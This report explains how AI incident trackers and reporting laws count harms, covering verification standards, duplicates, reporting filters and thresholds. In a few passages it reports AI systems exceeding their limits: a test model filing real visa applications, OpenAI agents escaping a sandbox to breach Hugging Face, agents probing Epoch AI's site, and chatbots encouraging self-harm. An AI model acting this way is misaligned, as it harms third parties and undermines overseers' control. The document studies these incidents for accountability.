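# Counting verified AI incidents and estimating the unreported ones

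## What an AI incident count measures

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system is implicated in harm, such as a driverless car hitting a cyclist, a cloned voice talking someone out of their savings, or a lender's software turning down people it should have accepted. Several organisations keep public databases of these events, which this report calls trackers. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged three trackers and counted 9,001 incidents recorded between January 2016 and early September 2026.

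That figure is not the number of harms AI has caused. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs the largest of the three, acknowledges in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* that its entries probably cover only a subset of incidents worldwide. Anyone who runs a tracker can publish only a verified count, which is the number of incidents that passed some stated check. Or they can also estimate what they missed, to approximate the true total, meaning all incidents of a defined kind in a period, reported or not. Readers can trace each entry in a verified count back to a source, but they learn nothing from it about the missing cases. An estimate covers those cases but relies on assumptions that are often hard to test.

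### What goes into the count

Both the count of verified incidents and the estimate of unreported ones depend on the definition of an incident, and there is no agreed definition. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) requires actual harm. The development, use or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not yet done so counts as a hazard, as does a near miss, where harm could have followed but did not.

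The AI Incident Database, an archive that volunteers contribute to and editors curate, defines incidents differently, including both alleged harm and "near harm". Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, limit near harm to cases where something independent of the system prevented the outcome. A robot moving dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power counts as near harm, but a robot detecting its own fault and shutting down usually doesn't. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count both near misses and harmful events as incidents, and found no consensus definition as of July 2025.

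Including hazards as well as incidents changes the total substantially. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor, so a report using that database could give a total of either 9,218 or 14,530 events.

Some events are hard to classify under any definition. In October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had been told to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Because the event caused no obvious injury or damage, it looks like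 a hazard in the OECD's terms. An editor at the AI Incident Database would have to decide whether the department had averted a harm or no harm was ever close.

An incident count also depends on whether a recurring failure, or one model harming many people, is counted as one incident or several. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an unsettled question. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases of chatbots encouraging or failing to discourage self-harm, and found 12 matching entries for 2025. Their software estimated that these entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, almost all of them from two entries that summarised whole classes of cases.

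### What "verified" can mean

In AI incident tracking, "verified" covers at least four levels of checking, although the word suggests that somebody established what happened. A verified count is hard to interpret without knowing which level applies.

The loosest standard for verifying an incident is that the press reported it. The OECD's monitor uses this standard. A news platform supplies clusters of articles, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. The OECD says it does not independently verify the articles' accuracy.

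Before accepting an incident, an editor at the AI Incident Database has to identify a specific event, a causal role for the AI system, a harm or near harm, and at least one source that supports all of this, and then check that the database doesn't already hold the event. Atherton and McGregor are explicit that the database records publicly documented allegations and does not adjudicate them. The editor verifies that a usable source makes the allegation and that the allegation fits the definition, but doesn't verify that it is true.

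A court or regulator may later confirm alleged wrongdoing. Under the database's guide, editors write "allegedly" or "reportedly" for a pending lawsuit but state a regulator's formal finding outright. If the parties settle without an admission, the wrongdoing stays "alleged", perhaps permanently.

The most demanding level is an investigation that establishes what happened and why, like those the US National Transportation Safety Board carries out after plane crashes. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, point out that AI trackers have no such investigative system to draw on, and that most incidents in the AI Incident Database lack official investigation reports. Reporting an incident to an authority does not guarantee an official investigation. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes a 2026 case in which OpenAI's AI agents breached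 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation, and California officials said the event fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The limited, voluntary investigations that followed produced concrete lessons but, in GovAI's view, left important questions open.

### Six filters between a harm and an entry

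Most harms never reach the point where anyone could verify them. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter a tracker: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. These filters work unevenly. Allmendinger and colleagues include among their incidents a November 2024 event in which Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Mengesha and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a harm that might be missed, in which a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises the residents of certain postcodes.

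First, somebody has to be able to notice the harm. The student could read the message on a screen. A borrower sees one refusal, and the bias shows up only when someone compares many applications, which only the lender can do. Sidhu and colleagues note that developers and deployers may also miss some diffuse harms, leaving only the people affected to detect them. Slow harms are also hard to detect. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 child-related incidents, gives as examples growing dependency and subtle persuasion, which rarely produce a distinct event that anyone could report.

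Next, someone must attribute the harm to AI. This is easy with the chatbot because the words came from the system. The borrower may not know that a model produced the score, and may blame the refusal on a low income or an unhelpful clerk. The AI Incident Database's working test is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Applying that test to a credit decision requires access to the model or to a large set of its decisions.

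A record of the incident then has to exist and survive. A chat leaves a transcript that the user can save. The lender may well log every score, but in the hypothetical case it eventually replaces the system and nobody identifies the pattern. Detailed records tend to stay with companies even when an event becomes public. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), incident databases lack the activity logs and system details that an analyst would need, while developers have full access to their own systems.

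Incentives matter most at the disclosure stage. A user with a shocking screenshot can post it, and once it spreads the company may issue a statement, which gives reporters a second source. The lender has no reason to publish evidence against itself, and no single borrower can afford to pursue the claim. Companies sometimes come forward, as Anthropic did over the visa forms. But when Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the US securities filings of the companies involved, they found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in those filings. Companies can also disclose incidents in blog posts or to regulators, but the result suggests that trackers would hold very little if they relied on what companies tell their investors. The child-safety study found a related gap on the victims' side. All its cases came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or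 platform, and none came from a child's own account.

Capture requires the tracker to pick up the report. An English-language story about Google is very easy to find, but a local newspaper's report about postcodes and loans may go for years without any contributor or news feed passing it on. Atherton and McGregor expect their own database to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting.

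The last filter is scope, and the chatbot case may not pass it. Under the guide, a reply is not an incident merely because it is false or offensive. Editors should look for something further, such as psychological injury or a user who relied on the answer. The credit model's disparity may also be left out, even if a researcher publishes it. If the study contains only statistics, with no identifiable decisions, the guide classifies it as an "issue", which is not included in the incident count. The same bias would qualify if a source traced it to an identifiable group of refused applicants. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) observes that databases that define an incident as a single event will rarely contain harms that accumulate.

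A harm must pass all six filters to be counted, so modest differences at each one multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that a dramatic chatbot failure has a 90% chance of passing each filter and a biased credit decision has a 50% chance. The tracker would then record about 53% of the chatbot failures but only 1.6% of the credit decisions, a 34-fold difference. The mix of harms in a tracker is therefore poor evidence of the mix in the world.

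### The arithmetic behind a count

One identity ties these pieces together:

count = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting rate + false or duplicate entries

Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as miles driven, conversations held or loan applications scored. The base rate is the harm per unit of exposure, and multiplying the two gives the true total. The reporting rate is the share of that total that passes all six filters and enters the count. The final term covers erroneous entries: events that did not happen, events in which AI played no part, and duplicates.

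Duplicates can greatly inflate an incident count. The OECD adds articles to an event for four days and warns that later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. When Mengesha and colleagues searched its monitor for US cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they got 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general trend stories, three individual cases remained.

The right-hand side has four unknowns, so many different combinations of values can produce the same count. Each row below is an invented example that gives a count of 60.

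| World | Uses (millions) | Harms per million uses | True total | Reporting rate | Real entries | False or duplicate entries | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 100 | 50% | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| B | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| C | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| D | 100 | 0.4 | 40 | 50% | 20 | 40 | 60 |

Each use is 250 times as dangerous in world C as in world D, but you can't tell that from the count of 60 alone. Worlds B and C have the same true total but probably call for different responses, because the technology in B is fairly safe and very widely used, while in C a tenth as many uses do the same damage.

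A tracker's count is a lower bound on the true total only if its entries are real and nobody has counted them twice. World D, where the count is 60 and the true total is 40, shows that the common assumption of a lower bound can fail. Mengesha and colleagues argue that underreporting is so severe that even a tracker with some overcounting probably stays below the true total for most kinds of harm. That seems right for self-harm. They estimate that in about 4 million conversations in 2025, a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. Both 77 and three are tiny beside that estimate. But the identity requires every term to refer to the same kind of event, so three divided by 4 million is not a reporting rate. The three cases involve actual suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm, whereas the estimate counts conversations regardless of what happened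 afterward.

Stricter verification excludes real incidents as well as false ones. If a count includes only incidents established by an official investigation, it will have very few false entries, but it will also miss nearly every real incident because so few are investigated. Accepting any press report captures more real incidents but also lets in more errors. Neither policy necessarily brings the count closer to the true total.

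### Three questions that need different data

An analyst can estimate the true total of AI incidents from a tracker by subtracting false and duplicate entries and dividing the remaining count by the reporting rate. This calculation does not depend on exposure. The reporting rate has to come from another source because it cannot be calculated from the tracker's own entries.

The base rate is the number of incidents per use, so estimating it requires a measure of exposure, meaning how much the systems are used. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against presenting incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure. A company with ten times the incidents of its rival may have 50 times the users. Researchers can sometimes estimate the base rate without an incident tracker, by sampling uses and checking how many went wrong.

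An incident count can show whether incidents are rising even if nobody knows what share of them is reported, provided that share stays the same and the count contains few errors. If the count then grows by half, the true total has also grown by half, whether the tracker catches 50% of incidents or 1%. But if the reporting rate doubles, the count doubles even when the number of incidents hasn't changed. Judging the trend therefore requires evidence that the reporting rate held steady, or a measure of how it changed.

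Whether harm is getting worse also depends on whether it is measured as a total or as a rate per use. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the harmful self-harm conversations described above rose by two thirds, from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, all US conversations in which people sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. The estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. In their own uncertainty calculation, the researchers give only about 59% weight to the reading that use grew while harm per use fell. If that reading is right, there are grounds to think the chatbots' safeguards improved, even though crisis services face a growing problem.

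## How public trackers turn news into counted incidents

Researchers who need a count of AI incidents mostly turn to three public trackers: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository. All three draw on much the same public reporting, but the two best-known totals differ roughly tenfold. In mid-November 2026, the highest-numbered entry on AIID's home page was Incident 1828. In early December, AIM listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. The ratio was similar earlier in the year, when Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in AIID and 14,530 incidents and hazards in AIM. The gap comes largely from how people and software turn articles into entries, which also determines the errors in each count.

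### From a submitted article to an AIID incident

AIID depends on what people submit. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the database, it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors and the rest from an unknown number of anonymous ones. Most submissions are news articles, but some are court filings, academic papers or social media posts. Most contributors submit articles they come across in their ordinary reading. A few run keyword alerts or use machine translation to search the foreign press.

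An editor files each submission as a "report" and then decides which incident it belongs to. Atherton and McGregor distinguish a report, which is a piece of evidence, from an incident, which is the database's own short account of an event. Only incidents add to the count. If a local newspaper describes a robotaxi blocking an ambulance and a regulator opens an investigation into it months later, the editor should attach the regulator's notice to the existing incident rather than open a new one. The same applies to later lawsuits, recalls and apologies. Before creating an incident, the editor has to search the existing records for the companies, places, case names and distinctive phrases in the source. AIID had about four submissions for every incident, which gives a rough idea of how much merging and rejecting goes on.

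The count also depends on what the editors search for. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 incidents that AIID added between May and July 2026. At least 15 of them concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Manipulated videos around an election there had prompted Atherton to work backwards through the local coverage. The same batch includes an alleged wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021 and a reported failure of Google's earthquake alerts in Turkey in 2023. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as the frequency of harm in a country or at a company, because they partly reflect what the editors researched. The Kosovo search probably made the database more complete, but it also made Kosovo look far more dangerous than neighbouring countries that nobody had searched as closely.

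An AIID total counts checked allegations rather than proven harms, as the database's titles show. Of the first 122 titles in Atherton's list, 116 contain a qualifier such as "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purported". Two of the six exceptions are lawsuits in which the court itself identified AI-generated citations.

After publication, editors add reports, correct names and dates, and merge records that turn out to describe the same incident. A merged record's old number redirects to the surviving one, so the highest incident number is slightly higher than the total number of incidents. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, writes that after eight years the database still constantly refines its criteria for accepting incidents. Editors might accept an event today that they would have rejected in 2020, or reject one they would have accepted then.

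### From a news feed to an AIM entry

AIM starts from a much wider intake, and software makes the decisions. According to the OECD, a news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor retrieves the events tagged with AI-related concepts, such as facial recognition or self-driving cars, which come to about 1,000 a day. These then pass through several steps:

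1. GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, reads the summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to any incident or hazard.
2. The larger GPT-4o sorts the remaining events into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories.
3. The models classify the individual articles in each event from their text, and the most common label wins. If the summary looked like an incident but two of the three articles read like hazards, the event becomes a hazard. If no article qualifies, the event drops out.
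4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and details such as the country and type of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are closest in meaning to the new one, and o3-mini judges whether any of them belongs with it. If none does, AIM gains an entry.

The vote in step 3 guards against one odd article, but it doesn't help when every outlet has rewritten the same mistaken wire story, because each rewrite counts as another vote for the mistake.

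The OECD's methodology gives two different figures for AIM's daily output, around 10 and an average of 30. The live list fits the higher one. According to OECD figures, it grew from about 18,935 entries when the newest was dated 10 November 2026 to about 19,565 when the newest was dated 2 December, or about 29 a day. Some of the growth may come from older events, because the OECD is also reprocessing entries from before November 2024, which an earlier machine-learning system had classified. AIM's totals for past years can therefore change without any new information about those years.

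AIM adds articles to an event within a four-day window, which the OECD chose to catch the peak of media coverage. This works for a car crash or a viral video, but not for a death that leads to a lawsuit, a ruling and a settlement, each reported months apart. Step 5 might still link these reports, but the OECD's warning about late coverage suggests that it often fails to.

For example, an AIM entry dated 2 December 2026 concerns Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors after it used pirated books to train its Claude models. Anthropic agreed to the settlement in September 2025. The entry mentions a Croatian novelist whose work was among the books, so a local angle had apparently brought the story back into the news. Anyone counting AIM entries by date would count this event under December 2026, more than a year late, and probably for the second time.

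AIM also picks up articles that don't describe one specific event. Some are what Mengesha and colleagues call "composite narratives", which combine several cases or describe a general pattern. Others are warnings. Of the nine entries in the stored list dated 2 December 2026, six were hazards. Five of those reported somebody's warning or advice: a British minister on cyberattacks against banks, the Swiss financial regulator on much the same subject, the Greek prime minister on election deepfakes, the US National Security Agency on encryption, and Elon Musk on human extinction. The sixth was about Chinese companies using desktop graphics chips to get around US export controls.

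Such entries stretch the OECD's own definition of a hazard, because Musk discussing human extinction on a podcast does not make it more likely. Under AIID's guide, by contrast, editors should leave out forecasts and speculative scenarios unless the source also documents a qualifying event.

### The AIAAIC repository

AIAAIC indexes similar public reports with different methods and tools, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). The word "controversies" in its name suggests that it covers more than harm. *Why We Need to Know More*, a 2022 conference poster by Turri and Dzombak, compared the details that the trackers record. AIID had fields for start and end dates, while AIAAIC gave only a year, along with the country, the sector and the system's operator. A year is enough for a rough annual count, but it makes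 duplicates harder to spot, because two reports of similar scams in the same country and year could describe one event or two.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, the study of child-related incidents, gives some idea of AIAAIC's relative reach. Its final collection included 1,143 incidents from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. In one of the AIAAIC incidents, at a high school near Baltimore in 2025, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student.

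### Where the tenfold gap comes from

Hazards explain a good part of the difference, since AIID mostly either rejects them or files them separately as "issues". Without AIM's 5,312 hazards the comparison is 9,218 against 1,460, or about six to one. (The two trackers also treat near misses differently.)

The remaining gap could mean that AIM finds many events that AIID's volunteers never see, or that AIM lists the same events several times. There is evidence for both. The child-safety study removed duplicates and still took 24 times as many incidents from AIM as from AIID. Where an event was in more than one tracker, the split depends on which copy the researchers kept, but that seems unlikely to account for a ratio of 24. AIM therefore probably does find many more incidents of child-related harm than AIID. A comparison on chatbots and self-harm gave a quite different result.

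### The same question put to both trackers

Mengesha and colleagues searched both trackers for incidents from 2024 and 2025 that matched their question about chatbots and self-harm. For AIID, they wrote a script that uses a language model to check whether each entry matches the question and to estimate how many harms it represents. AIM offers no bulk download, so they filtered it for US cases that involved chatbots or content generation and led to death, injury or psychological harm, downloaded the results in batches, and used a language model to find matches. They then inspected the matches.

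| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases in AIM after cleaning | 1 | 3 |
| Harms in those AIM cases | 1 | 4 |
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 |
| Individual cases among the AIID entries | 2 | 6 |
| Harms the language model assigned to the AIID entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 |

Most of the 77 AIM entries were reports of physical self-harm, stories about the lawsuits that followed, or composite articles about how badly chatbots respond to people in crisis. A policy analyst who relied on the raw entries would have reported a nearly tenfold rise in a year, although the number of cases had only risen from one to three.

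AIID's 12 entries had very little repetition, but only six described individual people. Three reported safety tests in which chatbots had given harmful replies. The last three were composites: a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on the platform Character.AI, a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote self-harm and other dangers. The OpenAI statement and the assessment of characters accounted for nearly all of the estimated harms.

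Even the 10,014 figure is not a lower bound, because a user who shows signs of suicidal thinking has not necessarily received a harmful reply. OpenAI's number is closer to a measure of exposure than of harm. The database entry recorded OpenAI's statement about its users, and a language model turned that statement into a count of harms.

After cleaning, the smaller tracker, AIID, had six individual cases and the larger one, AIM, had three. These figures are not strictly comparable, because AIID's six include suicidal thoughts, while AIM's three all involve physical acts. Even so, AIM's large lead in raw entries on this subject came almost entirely from repeats and summaries. The two counts also can't be added together, since both trackers may have recorded the same people.

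Self-harm is probably an extreme case, because a few deaths led to prominent lawsuits and every new filing brought another round of coverage. Applying the same reduction, from 77 to three, to all of AIM would be wrong. An analyst has to clean the entries separately for each type of harm.

### Cases that editors cannot settle

Removing duplicates is easy only if one can tell where an incident begins and ends. Paeth and colleagues, several of whom work on AIID, reviewed the more than 750 incidents then in the database and found four recurring difficulties.

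Some harms have no clear dates. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. It isn't clear when the algorithm entered the process. Many children went into foster care, so it is also hard to say when the harm ended. AIID has one entry for the scandal, although one could defend an entry for each family.

Other failures repeat many times, so if a translation system makes the same biased error for thousands of people, editors could in principle record thousands of incidents. Even serious events can be hard to tell apart. One AIID entry covers a US regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal crashes, and public reports on crashes like these often lack the technical details needed to distinguish them. AIID partly addresses this with "variants", which are distinct events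 that involve the same system as a known incident and have similar causes and harm. Editors can file a variant under the known incident, or give it its own entry if merging would hide something important.

Some harms to society may not show up in any one person's life. AIID includes a report that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues concede that it's unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed, but they kept the entry because they think polarising political debate can harm a society. The 2026 guide classes purely statistical findings as issues, which suggests that it would not count this report as an incident.

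Finally, some facts are impossible to establish. Deciding that AI caused a harm means judging what would have happened without the AI, which nobody can observe. Evidence may also be missing because a company never logged the system's outputs or somebody destroyed the logs. Paeth and colleagues expect a mandatory reporting system to face this problem too.

Because of these difficulties, entries vary widely in scale. Incident 1824 in AIID concerns a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. Incident 1585 covers more than 8,000 Discord users whom an automated moderation system reportedly banned by mistake. Yet when scammers in Florida used AI-generated pictures of missing dogs to demand money for vets' bills, the editors created separate entries for a couple looking for a puppy named Hazel and a family looking for a dog named Archer.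 These decisions are reasonable for readers who want to find and read individual cases, but a count of entries gives the two missing-dog cases twice the weight of a romance scam with more than 20,000 alleged victims.

The rules allow some deliberate double counting. Under the guide, a disinformation campaign and a notable video from that campaign can have separate entries if each is useful to look up on its own. The editors link the two records, but a simple count includes both.

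### How false entries get in

A false entry can easily describe a real event in which AI had no part, because reporters often infer AI use from how something looks. For example, language models are notorious for inventing court cases, so a nonexistent case in a brief now suggests a chatbot. But lawyers can also get citations wrong without AI, and a judge can punish the error without finding out how it arose. AIID's entry on *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* therefore calls the citations "purportedly AI-related". If a lawyer denied using AI and the court never resolved the matter, the case would satisfy a definition built on allegations but might not be an AI incident.

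Deepfakes carry a similar risk. According to one AIID entry, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok wrongly identified a genuine video of Israel's prime minister as AI-generated in March 2026. A journalist who trusted Grok would have reported a deepfake that didn't exist, and a tracker could have counted it. Atherton and McGregor caution that a detection tool's output may not be enough to establish that something is AI-generated. For a fatal crash into a Texas home, the evidence in AIID's title is the Tesla driver's reported statement that driver assistance was on. Data from the car could later confirm or contradict that statement.

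If later reporting undermines an incident, AIID's editors are supposed to revise the record, and they may reclassify or remove it if they can no longer show that AI played a role. AIM's methodology describes no similar process. Its software writes the summary and details when the entry is first published, usually within days of the event, when the facts are least certain. A correction published two weeks later falls outside the four-day window and could create a second entry.

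Most errors that researchers have documented so far are less dramatic than an invented event. They include AIM's repeats and warnings, and safety tests in AIID, which the current guide would normally exclude if the failure occurred only in the test. In the child-safety study, the reporting on 112 of the 1,331 incidents (8.4%) did not support any category of harm to an individual child. Those incidents may well have been real, but they show that an event can pass a tracker's checks even when the coverage doesn't make clear what happened to anyone.

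### The MIT tracker and the limits of automatic sorting

The AI Incident Tracker from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reuses AIID's reports. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), language models classify each incident under five taxonomies. Users can filter incidents by the kind of risk, by the severity of harm in MIT's ten categories, or by possible causes generated by the model. Because the tracker has the same gaps in coverage as AIID, adding the two totals would count incidents twice, and neither total can confirm the other.

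Because the classification is automatic, MIT set up a pilot study to test whether language models can classify incidents as consistently as experts do. It compared eight models with two expert reviewers who worked independently. Matching experts is a modest standard, since experts are not especially consistent. Two members of the child-safety team coded the same incidents separately, and the study measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They scored 0.73 on the type of harm and 0.67 on what had gone wrong. By convention, researchers want a value above 0.80 before they draw firm conclusions. Paeth and colleagues report a similar experience with a taxonomy of AI harms, where repeatedly refining the definitions and examples reduced the differences between annotators but did not eliminate them.

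Mengesha and colleagues also tested their own AIID script against a panel of people on two questions. The model's decisions differed from the panel's by no more than the panel members differed among themselves. The researchers call the test a sanity check because it had too few data points to be statistically meaningful.

Better agreement between the model and the experts would make tables of incidents by category more trustworthy, but it wouldn't show whether the underlying reports are accurate, since both read the same articles. If a newspaper wrongly blamed a chatbot, a perfect classifier would still put the false report in the correct category.

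### What the checked cases are good for

McGregor founded AIID on the model of aviation, where investigators study each failure so that others can avoid repeating it. The aim was not to measure how much harm AI causes, so the details of each case matter more than the total. Incident 1825, for example, concerns an autonomous bus in Toyooka, Japan, that hit a stone wall on 9 November 2026, the first day of a passenger trial. According to the city's notice, the accident happened at 11:31 a.m., after the bus swerved left to avoid a large oncoming vehicle. No one was hurt, and the cause was still under investigation. An engineer at another bus company could design a test from that description, but not from a count of accidents.

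A single sound case can also show that something is possible. In Incident 1828, AI agents taking part in a safety evaluation by Trajectory Labs tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that had no part in running the test. Epoch published its own report and left out the names of the models because it hadn't independently verified them. Anyone planning a similar evaluation now has good reason to control what the agents can reach, however often such events happen.

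Causes are harder to extract, but the records allow some analysis of them. One taxonomy applied to AIID separates a system's purpose, how it worked and the technical failure that probably led to the harm. Annotators mark each point as known or potential, and keep the passages they relied on along with their reasons. Others can then challenge a judgement, or upgrade it from potential to known when new evidence appears. Paeth and colleagues counted 188 incidents annotated this way.

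The public record matters more because companies have reasons not to keep their own. McGregor points out that a company's candid internal account of how its product hurt someone could be used against it in court. Without the public record, a journalist, lawyer or rival engineer may have nowhere to look up earlier failures.

Cleaned records can also support a lower bound on the number of incidents. If the allegations are true, the six individual self-harm cases in AIID imply at least six such cases in the United States in 2025. That figure can rise as editors add older cases. In mid-2026 they added an alleged suicide attempt in California from March 2025, which might also match the question. Such a small minimum hardly constrains the true total, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the lower bound has little effect on their results at current levels of reporting.

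A tracker can give a more useful minimum when its sources report the number of victims. Taiwanese prosecutors indicted 57 people over the romance scam and said it defrauded more than 20,000. If the courts uphold that figure, this one AIID entry will establish a higher minimum for AI-assisted fraud than hundreds of entries about single victims. To get the best minimum from a tracker, an analyst has to merge duplicate entries and then add up the documented victims across the remaining cases, leaving out any number a model estimated from a summary.

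## What mandatory reporting catches and misses

A press-based tracker can count only the incidents that somebody has made public. A reporting law obliges companies to tell an authority about every event above a threshold, even if no journalist has heard of it. The authority's count of these events would be complete only if companies noticed every one, connected it to their AI systems, decided that it was serious enough to report, and reported it. Events below the threshold aren't counted.

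### Who has to report what

The main rules in the European Union and the United States set very different thresholds.

| Rule | Who must report | What they report | To whom, and how fast | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act says pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents and possible fixes | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, without undue delay | No routine publication |
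| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring | Serious incidents | National authorities, within 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No routine publication |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days, or an authority such as the police within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A yearly summary, from 2027 |
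| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents | A state oversight office, within 72 hours | No routine publication of individual reports |
| US road safety agency's crash-reporting order | Named makers and operators of automated driving and advanced driver-assistance systems | Crashes | The agency, within five days for serious crashes and monthly for minor driverless ones | Individual crash records, with some details withheld |

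Under the EU Act, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property or the environment. A breach of laws that protect fundamental rights also counts, so the duty could cover a discriminatory credit model that never makes the news. But Article 73 depends on the Act's rules for high-risk systems. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone those rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for most uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 55, however, has applied since August 2025.

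SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a much higher threshold for reporting. It mainly covers catastrophic risks, which an analysis for the California Assembly describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers must report harm from such a catastrophe, as well as a death or injury that results from losing control of a model or from someone stealing or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They must also report a model that deceives them to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

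Outsiders will see little of what California receives because the Legislature exempted individual incident reports from the state's public-records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will produce a report on the incidents that developers and members of the public submit, according to LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and a new state office called DIGIT will monitor incidents and enforce the law (Matias and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*). Matias and Zhang point out that any law aimed at developers has a gap, because a company that releases a model's weights for anyone to download can no longer observe what the model does on other people's computers. They argue that the duty to report should extend to the businesses that build on and deploy these models.

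Under the crash-reporting order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) amended in June 2025, a company has to report a qualifying crash if the driving automation system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, whether or not the system was to blame. The company therefore can't keep a crash out of the data by blaming a human driver. But the count includes crashes that the software did nothing to cause, such as a person driving into the back of a stationary robotaxi. NHTSA warns that some cars transmit crash data automatically while others don't, so a manufacturer with better-connected cars may report more crashes without having more of them. Comparing manufacturers' safety also requires knowing how many miles their cars have driven.

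All these rules depend on companies complying. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If so, an incident that the press never hears about could stay hidden even when the law requires a report.

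### How the Hugging Face breach was counted

OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, an early test of these thresholds. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability internally when the agents escaped the test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed days later that its own models were responsible, so the public learned of the breach from the two companies rather than from a regulator.

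At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, asked whether California's reporting portal had received any reports. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, gave no number. He said that the state was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the OpenAI incident had not met the threshold, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). His office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

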